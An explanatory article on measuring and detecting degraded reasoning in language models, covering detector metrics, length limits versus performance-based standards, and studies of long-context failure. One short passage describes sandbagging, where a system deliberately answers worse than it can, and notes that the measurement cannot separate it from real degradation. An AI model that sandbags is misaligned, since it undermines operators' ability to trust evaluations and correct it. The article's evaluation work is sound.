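# Detecting degraded reasoning in AI systems under long contexts, distribution shift and adversarial inputs

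## What is degraded reasoning, and how is a detector of it scored?

Degraded reasoning is a drop in the quality of an AI system's reasoning under some condition, compared with the same system's reasoning on equally hard tasks without that condition. The systems are mostly large language models, whose prose usually stays fluent even when their reasoning gets worse, so style is a poor guide to reasoning quality. Detection methods look for other signs that are available before anyone has checked the answer.

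Suppose an assistant keeps a stock ledger for several warehouses. At turn 7 of the conversation, the user reports that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and the assistant credits them to warehouse C. Even if it makes no arithmetic errors over the next fifty turns, explains each step clearly and never contradicts itself, its totals for B will stay 40 too low. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn conversations of this sort and describes the same problem, in which replies that follow consistently from a wrong state show none of the usual symptoms of failure. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models may rely too heavily on their own past mistakes. They struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, though they can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is.

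### Degradation as a paired difference

Degradation is the difference D = A₀ − A₁, where A₀ is the share of tasks a system gets right without the stress and A₁ is the share it gets right with it, on tasks of matched difficulty. In one experiment, Şenol gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 48 arithmetic word problems whose details arrived over several turns. The model solved 43 when its context (everything it is given to read) held only the user's messages, and 33 when the context also held its own earlier replies. D is therefore 10/48, or 0.21. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.35, so 48 tasks give only a rough estimate.

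Using the same tasks in both conditions makes the estimated difference between them more precise. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is usually positive because a task that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain from this pairing "free" and gives an example where it cuts the variance by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing as a general rule. A null test is a further safeguard. It samples the same model twice under identical conditions to show how large a difference chance alone produces, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes one in its design.

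Difficulty is harder to match, because a question at turn 80 of a ledger may involve more items than one at turn 5, and accuracy would then fall even if the long conversation did no harm. Şenol graded his questions on a 12-level ladder so that he could compare early and late turns at the same level. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. Splitting the instructions also changed their wording, so they added a control in which the model received all the reworded pieces at once, as a list. They tested 15 models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models kept 95% of their original score with the list but lost 39% of it when the pieces came over several turns, so rewording explains little of that loss.

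A model's average score can fall because its best runs get worse or because its runs become less consistent. Laban and Hayashi separate the two by running every task ten times. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. Most of the degradation they measured was therefore a loss of reliability, since the same model could still do the same task on a good run.

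A low score under stress does not establish degradation, because the task may have been too hard for the system even without stress. In that case, A₀ is also low and D is close to zero. A small D from a weak model does not prove robustness either, since a score already near the floor cannot fall much further.

A drop can come from a changed model or setting rather than from the stress. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether language models could tell real bibliographic references from fabricated ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about 7% of the real references in May 2026 and about 15% in September, under the same model name and on the same test. A difference between A₀ measured in spring and A₁ measured in autumn may therefore come from the provider's updates. Rewording the prompt also changed the rate of wrong flags, by 10 to 37 percentage points in the four models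 tested this way.

Sandbagging is harder to exclude. A sandbagging system deliberately gives worse answers than it could, for instance because its training or instructions reward a low score. A model instructed to answer badly in long conversations would have the same D as a model that loses track in them, because the paired difference measures the size of a drop but not its cause. How large a drop counts as impairment depends on whether one sets the limit on performance or on some measured quantity such as input length.

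### Three kinds of stress

The stress in the ledger case is long context. The context grows with every turn, or a user supplies a very long document at the start, and the model must find the few relevant facts in it. In a conversation, the context also fills with the model's own replies, and nothing in the text marks which of them are wrong.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those its developers trained or tested it on. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the world changes after the training data are collected. For example, Kim and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references to papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, most likely because it treated unfamiliar papers as fabricated.

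Adversarial load consists of inputs that someone has chosen to make the system reason badly, such as a single message with a hidden false premise or steady pressure over many turns. The person choosing the inputs can also look for ones that the detector misses, so a detector's performance on ordinary failures may be a poor guide to its performance on adversarial ones.

### What an observer can see

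A detector can use only what its operator can access. An operator with output-only access sees the answers and, where the provider shows it, the reasoning trace (the intermediate text before the final answer). They can ask again, reword the question or compare several answers.

The next level adds token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A flat distribution suggests that the model had several plausible ways to continue. Providers differ in how many of these probabilities they release. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) could read probabilities for the 200 most probable tokens at each step from models with downloadable weights, but only the top 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They left out Anthropic's Claude models because they could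 get no token probabilities from them.

Activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes its input, give the fullest view. Reading them requires running the model oneself or having the developer's cooperation. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to recognise failure from the activations.

### Scoring the alarms

Whatever its input, a detector typically gives each answer a suspicion score and flags the answer when the score passes a threshold. Most of the literature tests failure detection, which means predicting whether a given output is wrong without access to the correct answer. This differs slightly from detecting degradation, because a system makes some errors even under the best conditions. Reasoning has degraded when the system gives wrong answers at a higher rate on equally hard tasks.

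The hit rate (also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, and it matters most to whoever has to check them. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its precision is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, its precision rises to about 77%.

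| Per 1,000 answers | 5% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 300 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 240 |
| False alarms | 95 | 70 |
| All alarms | 135 | 310 |
| Precision | 30% | 77% |
| Answers accepted without alarm | 865 | 690 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 10 (1.2%) | 60 (8.7%) |

Precision is πh / (πh + (1 − π)f), where π is the base rate of errors, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses this formula to restate a monitor's results at whatever base rate its users expect. Laboratory tests often contain about as many failures as successes, so precision can be much lower in use, where failures are rarer. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of references are fabricated, which they consider realistic for a conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of real references in their test, but at that base rate only about 16% of its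 flags would be right. No other independent tool they tested did better.

As reasoning worsens, an unchanged detector's alarms are more likely to be correct, and the answers it lets through are more likely to be wrong. The number of alarms also more than doubles, to 310, but that alone doesn't show that reasoning has declined, because the same number would appear if the error rate stayed at 5% and the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to about 28%. The table assumes that the detector's rates stay fixed, though stress can change them, as GPT-5.1's results on recent papers show.

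### Scores across all thresholds

Each threshold gives a different hit rate and false-alarm rate, so researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds. The most common summary is ROC AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC AUC does not depend on the error rate, so it is convenient for comparing results across data sets but cannot predict how many alarms will be false.

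PR-AUC summarises a detector's precision as its threshold is loosened to catch more failures. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that its chance level equals the failure rate, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing that rate. Failure rates in the experiments of Thoria and colleagues ranged from 5% to 84%. A PR-AUC of 0.6 would be excellent at a failure rate of 5% but worse than chance at 84%.

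Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots for data in which one class is rare. This is now standard advice, repeated in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute it as a general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). They prove that ROC AUC is one minus the average false-alarm rate, taken over thresholds set at the scores of the true failures. PR-AUC is also one minus an average over those thresholds, but each false-alarm rate is first divided by the share of all answers flagged at that threshold and multiplied by the share of sound answers. (At the single threshold of the 5% example, 1 − 0.95 × 0.10/0.135 gives 0.30, the precision found above.) The division gives extra weight to false alarms at strict thresholds, where the detector flags few answers, so PR-AUC suits an operator who can check only the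 few most suspicious answers. It is a poor fit where a missed failure does far more harm than a needless check, because the low-scoring failures then matter most and PR-AUC gives them the least weight, however rare failures are.

An operator can also score a detector on the answers it accepts. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define coverage as the share of answers accepted and selective risk as the error rate among them. At the 5% error rate, the example detector has a coverage of 86.5% and a selective risk of 1.2%. A stricter acceptance threshold would lower both. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) plots this trade-off for language models as a risk-coverage curve, and many studies report the area under it. Traub and colleagues object that this area gives far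 too much weight to the few failures in which the system was most confident. They propose dividing the number of undetected errors by the number of all answers, accepted or not (10 in 1,000 here, or 1%), and then averaging over thresholds. In their benchmark, this changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets.

### Scoring the timing

None of these measures shows when an alarm comes. For long answers or conversations, it is also useful to measure the detection delay, the time from the start of the failure to the first alarm. *SAFE* (2025), a study of robot-control models, averages the point of the first alarm across failed runs and counts a run with no alarm as detected at its end. Şenol counts an alarm as a detection if it comes within 33 turns after a scheduled change, and as false if it comes before the change.

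A detector can have an almost perfect ROC AUC and still give no early warning. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied answers that collapse into endless repetition in three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. Every such answer runs to the length limit, so a rule that fires at the limit separates failures from successes almost perfectly, but it always fires too late. Probes on the activations of one of the models, Apertus-8B, had a ROC AUC above 0.96 whichever layer they read, but the share of the last 256 tokens before the loop that they flagged was seven times as large at the best layer as at the worst. De Negri and colleagues propose first setting a maximum false-alarm rate, such as 5% of healthy answers, and then measuring how early the alarms come.

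It matters a good deal whether that budget is set per answer or per conversation. If turns are independent, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate per answer is almost certain to raise at least one false alarm in a 100-turn conversation with no degraded reasoning. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in such a conversation to 5% requires a rate of about 0.05% per answer, or one in two thousand.

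## Is impairment a failure to perform or a measured limit crossed?

An operator can define impairment in an AI system by a functional or a technical standard. Under a functional standard, a system is impaired when it no longer performs its task at the required level, whatever the cause. Under a technical standard, it is impaired when a measured quantity, such as input length or uncertainty, crosses a set limit, whether or not performance has dropped. The names come from how courts and employers judge impairment in people, not from machine learning.

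### Drink-driving and fitness for work

British drink-driving law uses both standards. Section 4 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive while unfit through drink or drugs, meaning that the person's ability to drive properly is impaired. A prosecutor must bring evidence of impairment, such as swerving or slurred speech. Section 5 creates a separate offence of driving with more than a prescribed amount of alcohol in the body, which section 11 set at 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. For this offence the measurement is enough, even if the person was driving well. The exact number is partly a policy choice. Scotland lowered its limit to 50 milligrams in 2014, although alcohol's effect on drivers had not changed.

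Section 4 covers only impairment from drink or drugs, so it is not a purely functional standard. A performance test at work can come closer. A short reaction-time task before a shift would identify a driver who responds too slowly, whether because of exhaustion, illness or drink. US federal rules for commercial drivers instead include a chemical limit. Under section 382.201 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a driver with an alcohol concentration of 0.04 or more may not do safety-sensitive work. Some chemical tests are even weaker evidence of present performance. A urine test for cannabis detects a breakdown product that can stay in the body for days or weeks after the effects have worn off.

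### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe a similar split in machine learning. They study runtime monitors, which reject a neural network's unsafe predictions during use. Researchers often test these monitors on how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should instead detect inputs that the network gets wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. A perfect monitor would accept every input in that set and reject all others.

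Difference from the training data is a technical criterion, because one can assess it without knowing whether the model's answer is right. Two networks trained on the same images share a training distribution, but they make different mistakes and so have different scopes.

The boundary of the training distribution is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs until a standard image classifier, ResNet-34, lost about 13% of its accuracy, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. We can't determine from the photographs alone whether they now count as out of distribution, and a monitor that rejected them all would discard mostly correct answers.

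To see how much the two criteria differ in practice, the team paired each of three common image collections with nine sets of out-of-distribution images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two types of network, this made 54 test scenarios. The team then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, one that flags every out-of-distribution image and nothing else. It did best with new kinds of object, but even there it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. On altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

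The share of errors that an out-of-distribution detector catches depends on how many inputs are new, so it could be far lower in ordinary use. Suppose a network is wrong on all inputs of a new kind and on 5% of familiar ones. If half of all inputs are new, a perfect detector catches 95% of the errors. If only 1% are new, it catches 17%, because most errors then occur on familiar inputs.

Good out-of-distribution results can also lead a developer to choose the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose internal features fall outside the ranges seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead at recognising out-of-distribution images. The team also took a simple version of Outside-the-Box and removed training images that the network had misclassified from its reference data. This raised the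 average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while average precision stayed at 68%.

These percentages come from small image classifiers and do not carry over to language models. The distinction still applies because it follows from the definitions, but the boundary is even harder to draw for a language model whose developer has not published its training data. Guérin and colleagues mention that the boundary can be made precise by counting a set of inputs as out of distribution when the model's accuracy on that set falls below a level chosen by the user. This bases the technical limit on how well the model performs.

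### Deriving a length limit from a drop in performance

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, derive a limit on input length from tests of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters and a context window of about 128,000 tokens. They had the model answer questions about 1,000 texts of different lengths and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

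Wang and colleagues define the degradation rate as the relative drop in score over the next step in length, (I(L) − I(L + ΔL)) / I(L), where I(L) is the score at length L. They call a length critical if this drop exceeds 30% and scores beyond it stay below half of the earlier level. The average score fell from 0.556 at 40% of the window to 0.302 at 50%, which they report as a 45.5% drop. (On the absolute scale of the previous section's paired difference D, the drop would be about 0.25.) Scores averaged 0.565 below 40% of the window and 0.278 above 50%, so the result only just meets the second condition. They place the critical length at 43.2% of the window, or about 55,000 tokens, and advise users to stay below 40%.

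This is a clear example of how to turn a functional standard into a technical one, but the number itself is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues kept every text at its natural length, because cutting a text can remove the information needed to answer and padding it can distort the model's behaviour. As a result, they never asked the same question at two lengths. The short texts all came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about brief passages, and the long ones from NarrativeQA, whose questions are about whole stories. Switching collections cannot by itself explain the drop, since texts on both sides of the critical length came from NarrativeQA. But longer stories may still have harder questions, in which case an effect of difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of length. The paper also gives the length of the short texts as 5% to 10% of the window in one place and below 1% in another.

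The precision of the estimate is also doubtful. Five methods of locating the threshold gave values between 41.8% and 45.0%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. However, four share the same filtering steps and search only between 30% and 60% of the window, and the fifth searches between 35% and 55%, so none could have placed the start of the decline at 20%. Before the search, Wang and colleagues also removed all scores of exactly 0 or 1. Their scoring gives a 1 to any answer that contains the reference answer word for word, so they discarded the clearest successes along with the complete failures.

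They acknowledge that one model and one task are not enough to generalise from. Qwen2.5-7B is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The 30% rule is a choice too, though it matters little here because average scores stayed nearly level up to 40% of the window and then fell steeply. Where performance declines gradually, an operator who could tolerate only a 10% drop would need a much shorter limit.

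Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a procedure that avoids the main weakness of this design. An engineer runs the same tasks at several context sizes, starting with only the material needed and then adding realistic neighbouring files, test output and earlier discussion. Each size needs repeated runs, because a single run cannot separate the effect of length from chance. The engineer finds the length at which each type of task begins to fail, then bases the limit on the shortest of these lengths among tasks that must stay reliable. The limit is set below that length by a safety margin, which should be larger where failures are harmful or hard to notice. It must also apply to text that accumulates during the work, since an agent can start well below the limit and cross it after a few searches and error logs. This is engineering advice, and Jarmak does not test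 whether limits set this way prevent failures.

### When the two standards disagree

Suppose the warehouse assistant handles 1,000 requests, of which 200 exceed its length limit. It gets 60 of those 200 wrong and 40 of the other 800. As a detector of wrong answers, the limit has a hit rate of 60%, a false-alarm rate of about 16% (140 of 900 correct answers) and a precision of 30%.

Only some of the 60 errors above the limit are due to degraded reasoning. If the long requests are as hard as the short ones, the assistant would have got about 10 of them wrong anyway, at its usual error rate of 5%. The remaining 50 are the effect of length, and D is 0.95 − 0.70, or 0.25. The counts don't show which 50 they are, so a functional standard applies more naturally to a group of requests than to a single answer.

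Dividing the requests by type shows all four combinations of the two standards. Suppose half of the long requests ask the assistant to look up one entry and half ask it to compare many. Forty of the short requests involve part codes from a new supplier that the model has never seen.

| | Performance held | Performance dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Limit crossed | 100 long look-ups, 3 wrong (3%) | 100 long comparisons, 57 wrong (57%) |
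| Limit not crossed | 760 ordinary short requests, 24 wrong (3%) | 40 short requests with new codes, 16 wrong (40%) |

The standards give the same result for the long comparisons and the ordinary short requests. They differ on the long look-ups, where a length limit blocks 97 correct answers to stop 3 wrong ones, and on the new part codes, where the assistant fails often but the limit doesn't flag the requests because they are short. Flagging the long comparisons and the new part codes, the two groups where performance really drops, would mean checking 140 requests instead of 200 and would catch 73 of the 100 errors instead of 60. However, the operator would first have to know the error rate in each group.

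### What each standard costs

The functional standard's main advantage is that it measures what the operator cares about. A wrong stock total does the same damage whether it came from a long conversation, an unfamiliar part code or an unannounced change to the model. The operator does not need to explain a failure to detect it, and will also notice failures that nobody anticipated.

Defining impairment as a failure to perform means that someone needs the correct answers, and if those were readily available, there would often be little reason to ask the assistant. Checking only a sample takes less work but is slow. An operator needs roughly 150 checked answers to have an 80% chance of noticing that an error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At ten checks a day that takes about two weeks, during which the assistant keeps making twice as many mistakes. People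 can also disagree about which tasks to test and what level of performance to require.

Software can enforce a length limit before the model responds by counting the tokens in a request and, if there are too many, refusing the request, shortening it or sending it to a person. Counting tokens doesn't require access to the model's internals or a judgement about its answer, and a user who objects can repeat the count. If the user disputes the limit itself, both sides can examine the data used to set it.

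A limit is still only a proxy for impairment. It can flag a system that is reasoning well or miss one that isn't, as the look-ups and the new part codes show. It can also encourage developers to stay under the limit without fixing the problem. For instance, a developer might replace a conversation's early turns with a summary that omits a line the system needed.

The two standards work best together. The operator checks answers to find where performance drops, then sets a limit there that software can apply immediately. The operator then keeps checking answers on both sides of the limit to see whether it is still in the right place, because checking only the flagged requests would never reveal the errors with the new part codes.

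### Re-measuring a limit after a change

An alcohol limit can stay useful for decades because human bodies change little. AI models change much faster, sometimes without notice. An operator who set a limit for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026, before its rate of wrong flags doubled in the test by Kim and colleagues, would have had no reason to suspect that the limit needed rechecking.

Jarmak recommends repeating the measurements after every consequential change to the model, the workload or the harness, which is the software that assembles the model's inputs and runs its tools. A new harness may add standing instructions that use up the safety margin before any work begins, or silently cut off long messages, making a software fault look like a weakness of the model. Comparing average scores is not enough, because a new model can be better on short inputs and worse on long ones, which may leave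 its overall score unchanged while its safe length shrinks.

A change of workload can make a limit less precise even when the model stays the same. In the warehouse example, suppose look-ups grow from 100 to 180 of the 200 long requests, and each type of request keeps the same error rate. Errors above the limit fall from 60 to about 17, and the limit's precision falls from 30% to about 8%. Staff would find that more than nine in ten flagged answers were correct and might start to ignore the flags, although the remaining comparisons would be as unreliable as before.

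### Verified performance or examined process

Two position papers from 2026 bear on the choice between the standards, though neither uses these terms. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that permission to use an AI system should depend on verified performance in a specific use, not on whether anyone can explain its internals. They compare this to licensing a surgeon. A medical board tests competence, monitors results and can withdraw the licence, all without a theory of how the surgeon's brain reaches a decision.

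Their case rests partly on how uneven AI performance is. In a field experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it. A general verdict on the model would have been wrong for one group of tasks or the other. They also cite a clinical study with a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal representations and how well the model dealt with them in its answers. Monitoring the internals might have suggested that the model was handling the hazards, while a functional test would have shown that it was failing to.

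Konrad and colleagues propose that every deployment report six things: how much of its real use falls within the authorised domain, how strong the checks on its outputs are, whether anyone monitors it after release, who is accountable, how affected people can appeal, and what would trigger its withdrawal. Each scores 0 or 1 and the lowest score decides, so a missing monitoring plan blocks authorisation however good the test results are. This is demanding by current standards. They cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, of which only 62 (9%) had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release. The evidence that a functional standard needs is often missing once a product is in use, even in a closely regulated field.

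Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that correct outputs are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a system reasons, because different mechanisms can produce the same answer. One system may break a problem into parts and solve each, while another recalls a similar problem from its training data. They score the same on a familiar test, but the second is likely to fail when the problems change. Konigsberg therefore wants researchers to also study the process behind the answers, for instance by examining a model's internal circuits or disabling some of its components.

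Konigsberg is concerned with what can be claimed about a system's intelligence, not when to allow or stop its use, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. His argument does expose a weakness in the functional standard, because a system can meet the required level through a process that will later break down. But one of his main examples of evidence about process comes from a functional test under stress. Researchers compared models' answers to school mathematics problems with and without an added irrelevant sentence, and the addition lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other early models by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. Measuring a model's internal activity still requires a functional standard, because a measurement becomes a sign of impairment only after someone has shown at what value the answers get worse.

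### Do any rules set a number?

No law or technical standard appears to set a numerical limit for AI reasoning comparable to the blood alcohol limit for driving. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) does set a numerical threshold for training computation, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That figure does not show whether the model's reasoning has got worse.

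For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use. Because the provider supplies the number and it describes performance, this is closer to a functional standard. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

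Konrad and colleagues also review the rules for AI in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous vehicles and criminal justice. They describe instruments such as pre-market review, bias audits, crash reports and the duty to give reasons for refusing credit, but no limit on how far a system's reasoning may decline. They propose documented thresholds at which someone must restrict or withdraw a system, but give no values for them.

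## What do long inputs and long conversations do to reasoning?

A length limit marks where a model's performance drops but doesn't explain why. In the warehouse ledger, a wrong total for warehouse B could have several causes. The model may miss the delivery at turn 7 or use an out-of-date total for B. The length of the conversation may harm its reasoning even when it has found the right lines. The total may depend on too long a chain of earlier entries. The model may also stop checking its work sooner than it would on a short input, or build on a wrong figure in one of its own replies. An operator who wants to detect or prevent such errors needs to know the cause, because deleting old messages would help with some of these problems and not others.

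### When the model can find the text and still fails

Long inputs can make a model less accurate even when it can find the relevant text, though researchers have often blamed long-context errors on failures to find that text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with unrelated essays. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only exact copies. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as at their original length, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24 percentage points.

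The essays might have distracted the model, so the team replaced them with blank spaces. At 30,000 spaces, Llama and a second small model, Mistral-7B, still lost at least 7 points on every task. When the team put all the spaces before the evidence, so that the question came right after the evidence, the losses reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Finally, the team masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the evidence 30,000 positions away from the question. Llama's accuracy fell from 86% to 67% on school mathematics and from 57% to 7% on short programming tasks.

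One of their examples shows that such a failure can be fluent. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly restated that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, then worked out that x2 is 100. Three steps later, it answered that it could not calculate x2 + 46 because it did not have x2's value.

The evidence for perfect retrieval comes from the two small models, because the commercial ones sometimes refused to recite long inputs. Even a model that can recite the evidence on request may fail to use it unprompted. Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics at about 26,000 tokens rose from 36% to 67% when it first recited the evidence and then solved the problem from the recitation alone. This gain would occur whether long inputs themselves impair reasoning or the model fails to use evidence it hasn't been asked to recite.

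Larger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 spaces in the input, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and about 3 or fewer on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The paper's results for Claude are hard to trust because it gives the version as 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another, and lists identical scores for two tasks at every length.

### Neutral filler and rival statements

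Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that retrieval depends much more on what fills a long input than on its length. Each test input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The rest was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or more statements of the same form, with nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. The small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but only 11% to 21% of the time with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of similar statements.

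The proposed mechanism is competition for attention. A model divides its attention among the tokens it has read, and the share that goes to the evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j)),

where s* is the evidence's attention score and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Thousands of dissimilar tokens with low scores add little to the sum, while a few near-copies of the evidence can halve its share. In 126,473 trials on five models of up to three billion parameters, log(1/a*) explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much probability the correct code lost. The logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, since Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed.

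Much of the loss in accuracy comes from contradictions in the input, so the result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Because the nouns were random, some of the added statements gave the river a second code. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when the river had only one code and 25% to 52% when it had more than one. Nothing in the input marks which code is correct, so even a perfect reasoner would have to guess. Statements about other nouns, which test whether a model can tell similar texts apart, reduced accuracy only slightly at these lengths. Their effect in longer inputs is unknown, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more gave the river more than one code.

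Real inputs often contain several possible answers, only one of which is correct. For example, a conversation about a ledger may include dozens of totals for warehouse B, but only the latest is valid. Liu cites earlier work in which accuracy on this kind of task fell steadily towards zero as updates accumulated.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu repeated the masking test on multiple-choice questions and also found a loss, of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. The papers disagree about what masking measures. In the river task, masking neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. This is probably because masking leaves a long gap in the token positions, of a kind that was absent from the model's training, so a drop under masking is poor evidence that length alone does harm.

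This objection does not apply to the visible spaces, which Liu also found harmful. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text up to 4,096 tokens, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with spaces. But a long run of spaces is itself a strange input. Neither paper settles whether a very long stretch of ordinary, non-distracting text damages reasoning, because the neutral-text test on these questions stops at 4,096 tokens and the essays may have been distracting.

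### Shorter reasoning

Tests on stronger models suggest another cause. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first alone and then after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labelled as old data. In a third condition, the model had to solve two unrelated problems from one message. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets.

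| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | With a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 62.4% (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) | 52.8% (5,635) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) | 64.0% (17,408) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 67.0% (13,653) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 70.8% (23,380) | 65.0% (19,630) |

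Every model reasoned more briefly and less accurately in both conditions. A second problem did at least as much harm as the plays despite adding far less text, so input length alone cannot explain the loss.

Most of the missing reasoning was checking done after the model had reached a candidate answer. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner when irrelevant text was added, but wrote 36% less after it. To find out whether the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model rewrite them. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text and 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The traces were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the added text.

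Skipping a check does little harm when the first answer is usually right. In repeated runs of 30 olympiad problems with Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, most of the loss in accuracy was on the medium and hard problems. An operator who tests a long-context system only on easy questions could therefore miss most of the decline.

Shorter reasoning is only part of the cause. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with seven billion parameters, until irrelevant text hardly changed the length of its traces. Adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a fall from 94.5% to 91.4% before the fine-tuning. The checks also work less well in a long context. Prompting Gemma 4 to check everything again at the end of its traces raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context, but to 71.8% with the plays removed.

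### Short traces as a warning sign

Reasoning length is a convenient signal because many providers report the number of reasoning tokens even when they hide the trace. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to track it. Models were given a formal grammar of up to several hundred rules and had to decide whether the grammar could generate a given string of up to 50 symbols. The work required by the standard method grows with the cube of the string's length, so a model using that method should reason for much longer about longer strings.

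OpenAI's models of spring 2025 used more tokens as the strings got longer, but only until they reached about a tenth of the allowance, after which their token use fell. The GPT-4.1 models' reasoning is visible, and a GPT-5 judge found that it shifted from applying the rules to guessing at roughly the string length where token use peaked. The traces of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini are hidden, but their token counts fell in the same way, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models also started to guess.

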